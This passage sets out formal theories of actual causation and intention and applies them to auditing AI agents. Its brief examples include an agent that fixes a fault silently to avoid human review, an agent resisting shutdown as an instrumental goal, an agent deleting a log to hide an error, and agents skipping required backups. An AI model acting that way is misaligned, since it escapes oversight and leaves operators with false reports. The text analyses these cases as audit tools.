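The difference was smaller in the repeat but still statistically significant. The midpoint of the repeat's scale is 4, so participants were on average neutral about whether the professor caused the problem. The experiments therefore support the ranking of the two causes better than they support any claim that the professor was "the" cause.

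The assistant's rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 when the professor also had permission, even though nothing about the assistant's own act had changed. We would expect this if people compare candidate causes with each other.

Courts make similar comparisons. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law counts Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he acted maliciously. Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce most of this by ranking Bob's carelessness as less abnormal than Anne's negligence, and her negligence as less abnormal than malice. The best witness for each person's conduct is a world where that person behaves well and the other behaves as they actually did. When Bob is careless, Anne's conduct has the more normal witness, because it contains only his carelessness, while the witness for his conduct contains her negligence.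 When Bob is malicious, his conduct has the more normal witness. The graded account still treats Anne as a cause in that case, though a worse one, so it does not match the law exactly. An agent that leaves a password in a public log is in Anne's position, and its share of the causal blame will depend on whether the person who used the password was careless or malicious.

### Frequent, permitted, expected or working properly

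An auditor has to choose among several meanings of "normal". It can mean what happens most often, or what morality, the law or an institution's policy permits. It can also mean what we assume until we learn otherwise, as when we assume that a bird flies and then learn that it is a penguin. For things with a function, such as hearts and spark plugs, it can mean working as they are supposed to.

These meanings of "normal" often go together, and people easily shift from one to another, sometimes with bad results. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of schools that forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, treating what most people do as what everyone should do. The pens experiment separates what is typical from what is permitted, because professors and assistants both typically took pens but only the assistants had permission.

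Suppose an agent's instructions require it to make a backup before every database update, but the logs show that agents on the system skip the backup 95% of the time. One day the agent skips the backup, the update contains a rare error, and the company loses its data. Let S be 1 if the agent skips the backup, E be 1 if the update contains an error, and L be 1 if data are lost, so that

L = min(S, E).

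In the actual world, the backup was skipped (S = 1), the error occurred (E = 1) and the loss followed (L = 1). The witness for the skipped backup is the world with S = 0, E = 1 and L = 0. If we take the default from the instructions, making a backup is normal, so the witness is more normal than the actual world and skipping the backup is a cause of the loss. If we take the default from the usage statistics, skipping is normal, so the witness is less normal and skipping is not a cause. The error is a cause under either default, because it is rare and nobody wanted it.

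An engineer who wants to know why the data disappeared on this day rather than any other can reasonably base the default on the statistics, which point to the error. An auditor assessing responsibility should base it on the instructions, because otherwise a group of agents could make a violation normal simply by repeating it. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood similarly worried that people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence, as with a neighbor who agrees to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbor is just as culpable, but that people would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing that neighbor. By the same reasoning, the model should also include a variable for an operator who had seen the 95% figure and kept using the agents.

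Some instructions cannot supply a default. If an agent's only relevant instruction is "don't cause problems", we have to know whether the agent caused the problem before we can tell whether it broke the rule. Halpern and Hitchcock make this point about norms of this form.

The law offers better models. A seat belt that breaks in a crash can count as a cause of a death if it fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard, courts will blame the circumstances of the crash. In contract law, the terms of the contract set the norm, and in tort law the norm is often what a reasonable person would have done. An auditor could likewise take the norm from regulations, the operator's contract or a written policy.

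Defaults give the modeler too much freedom unless they come from a source like this. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeler can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. An auditor should therefore write down each default and its source before working out the verdict.

### Could a better variable replace the defaults?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, think we should do without defaults altogether. When two stories seem to share a model but call for different verdicts, they suspect that the model leaves something out of one of the stories. In the antidote case, a modeler can add a variable PN for "the poison is neutralized", with the equations

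PN = min(1 − A, B)

VS = max(A, PN).

PN is 0 because there was no poison. These equations have the same form as those of the fine rock-throwing model, with the assassin's restraint in place of Suzy's hit and the antidote in place of Billy's throw. The antidote is therefore not a cause, or even part of one, under either version of the HP definition. It was not a cause under the normality ordering either. The assassin's restraint is now a cause, although it was not one under that ordering.

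Blanchard and Schaffer also object that the standards behind "normal" are unclear and can conflict, so that defaults "come close to a free parameter". They think people who blame the rule-breaker in experiments like the one about the pens show a bias, rather than using the concept of causation correctly. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, adds that if office rules about pens help determine what causes what, causation is no longer independent of our minds and language. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this consequence for actual causation, but not for the equations. They see judgments about actual causes as a specialized tool for assigning responsibility after the event, and do not find it odd for such a tool to depend on norms.

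Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, agrees that PN is arguably the better solution for the antidote. But he does not conclude that defaults are unnecessary. One of his reasons is that people do seem to take normality into account. Another is a voting example by Livengood. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district and neither of them votes. Jack is a Republican who knew that his party would win without him, while Jill is a Democrat who was disgusted by the whole process. The Republican wins. The 2005 version makes both abstentions causes of the victory, because if enough other people had voted differently, a vote for the Democrat from either Jack or Jill would have changed the result. But voting for the Democrat would be normal for Jill and very abnormal for Jack, so her abstention is a better cause than his. (Both witnesses also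 require many loyal Republicans to switch sides, so a strict rule might exclude Jill too. The graded comparison is safer.)

Halpern also points out that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace defaults about what is normal, and he suspects that there may be cases where no number of extra variables would help. He does prove that extra variables can correct the 2001 version of the HP definition whenever it wrongly counts a single event as a cause and the 2005 version does not.

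Another example from Halpern and Hitchcock makes this plausible. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled an assassination. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second adds poison only once the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause under both versions of the definition. Yet most people, though not all, say that the antidote did not save the victim, because the poison was added only because the antidote was there. PN does not help here, since the antidote did neutralize the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock instead exclude the witness, because it requires the second bodyguard to poison a drink with no antidote in it, which would make him a murderer rather than a fraud. An auditor might face a similar case if an agent fixed a security hole, then attacked the system to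 show that the fix worked.

In other cases, extra variables help and normality does not. Suppose a switch determines which of two batteries powers a lamp. Both batteries are charged, and the switch is set to the second. The 2005 version counts the first battery's charge as a cause of the light, because the light would depend on it if the switch were set to the first. That setting is not abnormal, so a normality ordering cannot exclude it. If we add a variable for whether power reaches the lamp by each route, the first battery's charge no longer counts as a cause, just as Billy's throw no longer counts once BH is added. When a router sends each request to one of two models, an auditor needs this kind of variable to avoid blaming the idle model for a bad answer.

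Another of Blanchard and Schaffer's rules is that a model should include only possibilities we are willing to take seriously. When flowers die because nobody waters them, we blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, though either could have watered them. They would leave the Queen out of the model because nobody seriously imagines her watering the flowers.

Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, replies that this only moves the norms to a worse place. Under the rule, someone who believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's job, and that the gardener isn't supposed to touch them, would build a model with a variable for the Queen and none for the gardener. One eccentric view would change the whole model. Defaults let people who disagree about norms share the same variables and equations, so they can see where they disagree. Similarly, if a vendor thinks it unrealistic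 for a human to review every command its agent runs, it should include a variable for human review and argue that the normal value is "no review". If it leaves the variable out, readers of the audit may never realize that this assumption is open to dispute.

McDonald agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer that better variables are the solution, but thinks their advice to capture a situation's "essential structure" is too vague. McDonald instead recommends including partially mediating variables, roughly those that carry some but not all of one variable's influence on another. PN and BH are both examples. In PN, adding poison affects the victim both directly and by giving the antidote something to neutralize. This advice gives an auditor something definite to look for, though it doesn't help with the skipped backup, where the dispute is about which rule applies. *Causation, Production, and Dependence*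 presents a theory designed to give the same verdict whichever model we use, but even that theory requires the modeler to label values as default or deviant.

### Verdicts that never settle

With extra variables in the models, Billy, the antidote and the first battery no longer count as causes. It would be worrying if adding more could make them causes again, because there is always another variable to add.

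A modeler can change a verdict by changing the story, for instance by giving Billy's rock a new way to break the bottle. To set such cases aside, Halpern defines a conservative extension, which keeps all the exogenous and endogenous variables of the original model M and adds new endogenous ones. For each original endogenous variable, if we set all the other original ones to any values, that variable must take the same value in the new model as in M, in every context. The two models then agree about every intervention on the original variables. The fine rock-throwing model is a conservative extension of the coarse one, and it changes Billy's throw from a cause to a non-cause under the 2005 version.

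Halpern shows that under the 2005 version, conservative extensions can change a verdict back and forth forever. The construction starts with two unrelated variables, A and B, that both equal 1:

- M₀ contains only A and B. Changing A makes no difference to B, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1.
- M₁ adds X₁, which the context sets to 1. B is now 0 if A and X₁ are both 0, and otherwise 1. If we suppose that X₁ is 0, then B depends on A, so A = 1 is a cause.
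- M₂ adds Y₁, with the equation Y₁ = X₁. B is now 0 if A, X₁ and Y₁ are all 0, or if A is 1 and X₁ and Y₁ differ. We can again suppose that X₁ is 0, but part (b) of the definition requires B to stay at 1 when A is 1 and Y₁ returns to its actual value of 1. X₁ and Y₁ then differ, so B is 0. The test fails, and A = 1 is not a cause.
- M₃ adds X₂, which works as X₁ did in M₁, so A = 1 is a cause again. M₄ adds Y₂ to cancel it, and so on.

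Each model is a conservative extension of the one before. The actual value of X₁ is 1, so B behaves in M₁ exactly as it did in M₀ unless someone intervenes on X₁. Similarly, Y₁ matches X₁ unless someone intervenes to make them differ.

The modified version has the same problem. A = 1 is never a cause by itself in this sequence, but it alternates between being part of a cause and not being part of one. In M₁, B changes only if we change A and X₁ together, so both are parts of a cause. In M₂, changing X₁ alone while holding Y₁ at 1 is enough to change B, so A is no longer part of a cause.

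The bodyguard example can follow the same pattern. If we add a variable for a possible assassin, the antidote counts as a cause of the survival. If we add another for whether the antidote neutralized that assassin's poison, the antidote no longer counts as a cause. We can then add variables for a second possible assassin and a third.

### What normality guarantees

Every "cause" verdict in that sequence depends on supposing something abnormal, such as X₁ being 0 when it is normally 1, or yet another assassin being at work. Suppose the normality ordering must respect the new variables' equations, meaning that a world is not at least as normal as the actual one if a new variable has a value other than the one its equation gives in the actual context. Suppose the new ordering must also agree with the old one about which interventions on the original variables lead to worlds at least as normal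 as the actual one. Halpern shows that, under these conditions, a single event that is not a cause in the original model is not a cause in any conservative extension.

To see why, suppose the event did become a cause in the larger model. It would need a witness. If the new variables in this witness all follow their equations, the same changes to the original variables would already have been a witness in the original model. If some new variable breaks its equation, the witness isn't normal enough to count.

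Adding variables can therefore change the answer from "cause" to "not a cause", but can't change it back. In the fault-tree example, muting the alarm became a cause only because an added variable let us suppose that the service kept its storage when the disk failed. If that world is less normal than the actual one, muting the alarm is still not a cause, even with the added variable.

The guarantee is weaker when the candidate cause consists of several events. Halpern gives an example in which a voter's ballot passes through two scanners. At first, the record in one scanner is a cause by itself, so the minimality condition prevents the two records from being a joint cause. After a variable is added, the single record is no longer a cause, but the pair is. After another is added, the pair is no longer a cause either. The verdict on a joint cause can change from "no" to "yes" only once, and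 only if part of that joint cause was already a cause.

### When an auditor can stop

Once the conditions hold, adding more variables will not overturn a finding that the agent's act was not a cause, but it might overturn a finding that the act was a cause. Before blaming an agent, an auditor should therefore look for a variable that could clear it, such as which command arrived first or whether the threat it responded to was real. Halpern advises including variables that describe the mechanism, especially if the outcome could have come about in more than one way.

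The auditor can stop adding variables only when the ones left out had their normal values, so before clearing an agent, the auditor should check for anything unusual at the time. The guarantee covers only new variables whose actual values were the normal ones. Halpern admits that this is a strong assumption, but he thinks it is often reasonable in practice because we tend not to mention things that are as we expect them to be. Suppose an agent sends a malformed request and a server crashes, but the server also had a memory leak that would have crashed it anyway. If the auditor's model treats the leak as part of the background, the request makes no difference and is not a cause. Adding a variable for the leak lets the auditor consider what would have happened without it, which is a more normal situation than the actual one. The crash then depends on the request, so the request becomes a cause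 under the 2005 version.

This rule does not carry over to the modified version, because requiring worlds to respect the equations would give the wrong verdict on Suzy. The only witness for her throw alone as a cause is a world in which she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock still fails to hit the bottle. That world violates the equation for BH, so the ordering would exclude it, and the two throws would again be a joint cause. The 2005 version avoids this by using the world in which neither child throws.

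An auditor who prefers the modified version can still use an earlier test by Halpern and Hitchcock. If the verdict stays the same in every further extension, the auditor has a strong reason to accept the current model. If it keeps changing, an opposing lawyer can fairly object to any model in the sequence. In practice the auditor can try only a few extensions, so it makes sense to start with the variables the other side is most likely to propose.

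## Testing whether an outcome was a means or a side effect

Once an auditor has shown that an agent's act caused a harm, the next question is whether the agent intended it. With the vanishing workman, we took something away and checked whether the plan still worked. In the counterfactual intent test, we instead suppose that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, and check whether another act would then serve the agent at least as well. Suppose someone turns on the heating to warm the house, and the boiler's noise wakes the cat. If the house were going to be warm anyway, they would leave the heating off, so warming the house was a reason for the act. But they would still turn it on if the cat were going to wake up anyway, so waking the cat was a side effect.

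### Holding outcomes fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this test into a definition. They add to the causal model a probability for each situation the agent considered possible before acting, and a utility function that gives a number to every complete assignment of values to the variables. They assume the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by those probabilities.

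Let EU(a) be the expected utility of the act a. Let EU(a′, O ← oₐ) be the expected utility of a different act a′ when we hold the variables in the set O at the values that a would have given them. The reference set contains the alternative acts with which we compare a. The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ ← o′ₐ) for at least one act a′ in the reference set. With these outcomes guaranteed, some other act is at least as good.
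- Minimality: no smaller part of O′ is sufficient. This includes the empty set, so a must be strictly better than every act in the reference set when we hold nothing fixed.

One of their examples shows why the definition needs sets. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's death is worth nothing, and Louis ignores the risk of prison. Planting the bomb gives him 100. If we hold Rufus's death fixed, doing nothing also gives him 100, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If we hold only Sibella's death fixed, doing nothing gives him 0. If we hold both deaths fixed, doing nothing gives him 100 again, but holding Rufus's death fixed was enough, so minimality excludes Sibella's death.

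Now suppose each death is worth 50. If we hold only one death fixed, doing nothing gives Louis 50, so he would still plant the bomb for the sake of the other. A test that considered one outcome at a time would therefore find that he intended neither death. If we hold both fixed, doing nothing gives him 100, and no smaller set is sufficient, so he intends to affect both. Similarly, an agent that deletes a log partly to free disk space and partly to hide an error might still delete it for either reason alone.

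### From a variable to a particular outcome

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step. The agent intends to bring about O = o if it intends to affect O, it believes that the act might lead to O = o, and no other value of O that it considers possible has a higher expected utility. The surgeon whose lung-cancer patient died did not intend the death, because the surgeon also considered a cure possible and a cure had a higher expected utility.

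This last requirement is so strict that someone who buys a lottery ticket counts as intending only to win the top prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" is a better word when success is unlikely, and that it may then make sense to count every reasonably good outcome.

### Calculating the loop case

On Thomson's loop, the trolley will kill the five unless it hits the man on the side track. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever, TH be 1 if the trolley hits the man, D be 1 if he dies, and TS be 1 if the trolley stops before it reaches the five. The equations are

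TH = A

D = TH

TS = TH.

Suppose each death adds −1 to the agent's utility and pulling the lever itself adds −0.1. Pulling it kills one person, for a total of −1.1, while not pulling it kills five, for a total of −5. Not pulling is the only alternative, so we calculate its utility with different outcomes held fixed. The last column uses a coarser model that drops TH and sets D = A and TS = D.

| Held fixed | Utility of not pulling, with "hit" and "dies" separate | Utility of not pulling, with "hit" and "dies" merged |
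|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −5 |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | (no such variable) |
| The man dies | −6 | −1 |
| The trolley stops before the five | 0 | 0 |

An outcome is sufficient by itself if the number is at least −1.1. In the model with separate variables, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man and to stop, but does not intend the man to die, because guaranteeing his death without the hit would only add a sixth victim. In the merged model, his death stops the trolley, so the bystander intends it. The second step makes no difference, since pulling the lever can lead to only one value of each variable.

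If the man died without the trolley hitting him, the five would still live in the merged model but not in the finer one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the merged model suits someone who cannot imagine a hit that does not kill, though deciding which model is right is a separate problem.

In the finer model, the bystander can intend the hit but not the death, even though pulling the lever brings about both. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which someone intends one thing but not another, despite knowing that the two are equivalent.

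On the original diverging tracks, the man's death is a side effect. Pulling the lever gives −1.1, while not pulling it gives −6 if we hold his death fixed and 0 if we hold the survival of the five fixed. Now suppose the man was about to blow up ten other people. Pulling the lever still gives −1.1. Not pulling it gives −6 if we hold only his death fixed, because the five die, and −10 if we hold only the survival of the five fixed, because the ten die. If we hold both fixed, not pulling gives −1, which is better than −1.1, so the bystander now intends both to kill the man and to save the five.

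To apply minimality, an auditor has to check every smaller set, including those that leave out the harm. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates the condition to cover only the smaller sets that contain the outcome in question. Taken literally, this would make the man's death intended even with separate variables. Holding D and TS fixed together gives −1, which is sufficient, but holding D fixed alone is not sufficient. We can rule out the pair only by checking TS alone, which is also sufficient.

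A rival test gives the same two verdicts, depending on the model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a proposal by the legal philosopher Antony Duff that people intend the effects without which they would regard their action as a failure. To apply this test, we keep the act and remove the effect. With separate variables, a bystander who pulls the lever and sees the man survive the hit has done better than expected, with a utility of −0.1, so the man's death counts as unintended. In the merged model, the man's survival means that the trolley doesn't stop and the five die. The bystander has then failed, so the man's death counts as intended.

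### A student who does not intend to get a job

The finer model removes an intention in the loop case, but a finer model can also add one, as in an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers. A student who studies will get good grades (G), and good grades will lead to a job (J), so J = G. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1, and the grades and the job each add 10, so studying gives 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 and not studying gives 0.

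If we hold the job fixed and the student doesn't study, she gets only 10, because her grades are still poor. If we hold the good grades fixed, she also gets the job, so she gets 20 without studying. The grades are sufficient by themselves, and minimality excludes any larger set that contains them. According to the definition, the student intends to get good grades but doesn't intend to get a job, although she values both equally.

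Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable S for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, with S = G. Holding both S and J fixed gives the student 20 without studying, while holding only one fixed gives 10. The pair is sufficient and minimal, so she now intends to get the job, and she still intends to get good grades.

This works only if the value of the grades moves to the new variable. If the grades keep their value of 10 and S has none, holding S and J fixed gives 10, and the job is still unintended. If we split the 10 between the grades and S, S must get at least 9, because the total must reach 19. The new variable doesn't change the equations for G and J, so the verdict changes because of the new account of what the student cares about.

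In the original model, the definition doesn't count the job as intended because the grades themselves are worth more to her than the effort of studying, so she has enough reason to study without the job. If the grades were valuable only as a way to get the job, the definition would count both as intended. An auditor can therefore reduce the problem by assigning utility only to what the agent ultimately wants, not to the steps toward it. Otherwise, a model that assigns utility to obtaining a password as well as to using it might imply that the agent never intended to get into the account.

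Halpern's guarantee was that, under certain conditions, adding variables could change the verdict on an act from cause to non-cause, but not the reverse. An auditor can't rely on a similar guarantee for intention. Adding detail removed the finding that the bystander intended the death, but it produced a new finding of intention in the student's case.

### Choosing the alternatives

The verdict also depends on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that including every other act can hide an obvious intention. Suppose a philanthropist cares equally about schools and clinics. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has an overhead cost of 1. He chooses program 1, which gives him 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If we hold the 5 schools fixed, program 2 gives him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools are sufficient by themselves. If we hold the 4 clinics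 fixed, program 2 gives him only 5. He therefore intends to support the schools but not the clinics. If we compare program 1 only with doing nothing, neither the schools nor the clinics are sufficient alone, so he intends to support both.

A choice between two jobs has the same structure, but either reference set seems reasonable in this case. Both jobs pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to the man choosing, and the work itself is worth −1 to him. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second would please his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first job, for a total of 7.

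If the alternative is not working, holding the money fixed gives him 5 and holding his girlfriend's reaction fixed gives him 3. Neither is enough alone, but together they give him 8, so he intends both. If everyone expected him to take the second job, that job becomes the alternative. Holding his girlfriend's reaction fixed then gives him 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9, while holding the money fixed gives him only 6, so he intends only to impress his girlfriend. He would have earned the money in either job, so the money doesn't explain why he chose this one.

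The reference set can also reveal a motive. Suppose someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, save George without ruining them, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and the time and trouble of a rescue subtract 1. Saving George gives 9, saving Tom and Jim gives 8.5, and doing nothing gives 0, so the rescuer saves George.

If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George, because holding the shoes intact doesn't make doing nothing any better. But if we add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the set, holding the shoes intact makes that rescue worth 19, so avoiding damage to the shoes was also a reason for the choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend including in the reference set the act that society regards as the moral one, and more generally the acts that seem appropriate from different points of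 view.

For an AI agent, the alternative that matters will often be the act it was required to take. Suppose an agent can fix a fault silently, fix it and report it, or do nothing. The fix is worth 10 to the agent, and reporting triggers a human review that lowers that value by 2, so the agent fixes the fault silently. If we compare this only with doing nothing, the agent intended to fix the fault, and avoiding the review was a side effect. If the reference set also includes fixing and reporting, then holding the absence of a review fixed makes reporting worth 10, the same as the silent fix. The agent therefore also intended to avoid the review, which an auditor who left reporting out of the reference set would miss.

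The auditor should leave out of the reference set any alternative that is exactly as good for the agent as what it did. Suppose an agent could have erased a file with either of two equally convenient commands. If the reference set for one includes the other, the empty set is already sufficient, so by this test the agent intends nothing. The auditor should therefore count the two commands as one act.

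### Certain harms that the agent did not intend

The test identifies only an agent's reasons for acting, so a harm that was certain to follow can count as unintended. Ashton illustrates this with an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on the plane. The insurance is worth 100, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value k, so planting the bomb gives 100 + k. If we hold the payout fixed, so that the owner gets it either way, shopping gives 101 and is the better choice. The owner therefore intends to collect the insurance. If we hold the deaths fixed instead, shopping gives 1 + k, which is 99 less than planting the bomb, so the owner doesn't intend the deaths, whatever the value of k.

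English law can still treat this as murder. Under oblique intent, a jury may find that defendants intended a death or serious injury if it was a virtual certainty and they knew it. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that side effects are always unintended in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, so it adds a separate category. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the act alone or given that the act achieves what the agent intended.

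The second alternative covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the owner collects the insurance, they will certainly have died. Oblique intent also doesn't depend on how much the agent valued the side effect, though an auditor still has to establish what the agent was trying to do.

Ashton also objects that the test needs utilities for impossible situations. To hold the payout fixed while the owner goes shopping, we have to say how much the owner would value an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded. Ashton asks whether an answer of 100 would mean that the utility function already contains hidden causal assumptions. The loop calculation has the same problem, because it assigns −1 to a world where the trolley hits a man on a track it never entered.

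### Intending an outcome in some contexts but not others

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) keep the counterfactual test but replace the second step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They found that requiring the best possible outcome can count an agent as intending something it has no control over, and can exclude the actual reason for its choice.

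Their example is a recommender system that tries to maximize viewing time. Some viewers fall asleep with the app running, whatever the system recommends. Suppose this happens 10% of the time and gives the system a utility of 8. A viewer who stays awake gives it a utility of 1 if they keep watching and 0 if they stop. Addictive videos keep every viewer who stays awake watching, while dull ones keep none. The addictive policy then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, and the dull policy has 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

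If we hold viewing time fixed, the dull policy also gives 1.7, so the system intends to affect viewing time. But the best value of viewing time is the one where the app runs all night. Under the older definition, the system therefore intends viewers to leave the app on while they sleep, which it can't influence. That definition also implies that the system doesn't intend waking viewers to keep watching, even though it chose addictive videos for that purpose.

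Ward and colleagues avoid this by holding an outcome fixed only in some contexts. They also judge whole policies, which specify what the agent does for each thing it might observe. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome O in a context e if the following conditions hold:

- There is a set Y of variables that includes O, and for each variable in Y there is a set of contexts. The set for O includes e.
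- Suppose we hold each variable in Y at the value that π would give it, but only in that variable's own contexts. Some policy in the reference set then has at least as high an expected utility as π.
- No smaller choice of variables or contexts would be sufficient.

For the recommender, holding viewing time fixed in the contexts where the viewer stays awake is enough. The dull policy then gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The contexts where the viewer falls asleep are unnecessary, so minimality excludes them. The system therefore intentionally causes viewers who are awake to keep watching, but it doesn't intentionally cause the app to run all night.

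The new definition also applies to the surgeon case without having to identify the best outcome. Guaranteeing the patient's survival removes the reason to operate in contexts where the operation would succeed. If the patient would die either way, holding the death fixed changes nothing.

However, it makes intention no less dependent on the choice of variables. With only one context, as in the loop and the student example, it reduces to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first step and gives the same verdicts.

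### Whose causal model?

All the calculations so far use the agent's subjective model, which represents what the agent believed rather than how things really were. In an example by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him gets so agitated thinking about it that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but his model didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. An agent is in a similar position if it wipes a production database that it believes is a disposable copy.

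*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) uses another version of the counterfactual test, in which an effect was intended if the act would not have happened without that intention. It adds that observers can understand someone's intention only if they use the same causal model as the person acting. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to several interacting agents and assume that all of them know the structure of the situation. They think this more objective view may suit an arbiter or a system designer. But this assumption can lead an auditor to attribute knowledge to an agent that the agent never had, so the auditor should say whether the verdict uses the agent's own model or the more objective one.

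Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model. Because the set of outcomes held fixed is minimal, the alternative policy must become worse than the agent's own if we stop holding this outcome fixed but keep the rest of the set fixed. The outcome must therefore change when the agent decides differently and the other variables keep their actual values, which is what the modified HP definition requires. The decision may not have been an actual cause in the real world, since the agent's model may have been wrong.

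Ward and colleagues go on to say that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) makes a similar claim about outcomes the agent cannot influence. But their proof considers only but-for dependence, and a backup gives a counterexample. Suppose Suzy knows that Billy will throw if she doesn't. A broken bottle is worth 10 to her, throwing costs her 1, and she loses 3 if Billy throws, because she wants to keep him out of trouble. If she throws, she gets 9. If she doesn't, Billy breaks the bottle and she gets 7. The effect of holding outcomes fixed is:

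| Held fixed | Suzy's utility if she does not throw |
|---|---|
| The bottle shatters | 7 |
| Billy does not throw | 0 |
| The bottle shatters and Billy does not throw | 10 |

Only the last row reaches 9. The two outcomes form a minimal set, so Suzy intentionally causes the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered anyway. This verdict seems right, since she wanted the bottle broken without Billy's involvement. So an agent can intend a harm even if it knows that another agent is ready to cause the same harm. If Suzy didn't mind Billy throwing, she would get 10 by leaving it to him, and breaking the bottle would give her no reason to throw.

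### What the graph can rule out

An auditor can sometimes rule out an intention from the graph of arrows between the variables, without knowing any utility values. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to something it values. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob doesn't care about the car, no arrow leads from the car to his utility, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

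The existence of a path shows only that the outcome could have been intended. Ward and colleagues show that for any graph with such a path, some equations and probabilities would make the outcome intended, but the actual ones might not. In the finer loop model, the bystander regrets the man's death, so a path runs from the lever through the hit and the death to the bystander's utility. The calculation still shows that the bystander didn't intend the death. Similarly, if Bob felt bad about the car, the graph alone would no longer rule out that he intended to destroy it, although he would have even less reason to do so.

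The same kind of path identifies possible instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it has finished. Each step lies on a path to the coffee. Ward and colleagues count all of them as intended if they are necessary, because the robot would skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. An auditor who finds that an agent resisted a shutdown can therefore treat the resistance as intended without supposing that the agent valued its own survival. (They also have a version of the definition based only on behavior, which they try out on language models.)

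### Do people judge intention this way?

The earlier paper *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives some evidence about human judgments. Its test removes outcomes from a diagram of the agent's decision and checks whether the agent's best plan changes. The intended outcomes are the smallest set whose removal changes the plan. For the loop, the test also implies that the bystander intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

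In an online experiment, 100 people saw 11 versions of the trolley problem in which a man called Hank threw the switch. Each track had one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on it. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. When his brother was on one of the tracks, they also rated how far Hank believed that only loved ones should be valued.

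Participants didn't know Hank's utilities, so the researchers modeled them as inferring his motives from what he did. The model started with a 5% chance that Hank wanted the people on any given track dead and a 10% chance that he wanted to kill as many people as possible. It also started with a 55% chance that he put loved ones first, in which case his brother counted as much as 30 strangers. The researchers predicted whether people would find the act permissible by weighting his inferred intention at 0.8 and the number of lives saved or lost at 0.2.

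The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' average responses, and a simpler version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95. In all 11 versions of the scenario, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than to kill them. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it sent the trolley toward his brother. When Hank killed two strangers and saved one, participants tended to think he had meant to kill them, but if the person he saved was his brother, they inferred instead that he put loved ones first.

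These results support the idea that people infer an agent's intentions from its choices, but they provide little evidence about means and side effects. All 11 versions used diverging tracks, so no death was needed to save anyone. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible there than on diverging tracks. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so an intention to hit the man could explain the difference, but they did not test that explanation quantitatively.

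Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a case where a single act gives a misleading picture of the agent's intentions. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. An agent who throws the first switch seems to be sending the trolley toward the five. If the agent plans to throw the second switch as well, nobody dies, and the agent intends to save all six. They expect people to find the first step permissible for that reason, though they had not yet tested this. An auditor who assesses an AI agent's commands one at a time could make the same mistake about an agent that takes a server offline as the first step in restoring it from a backup.

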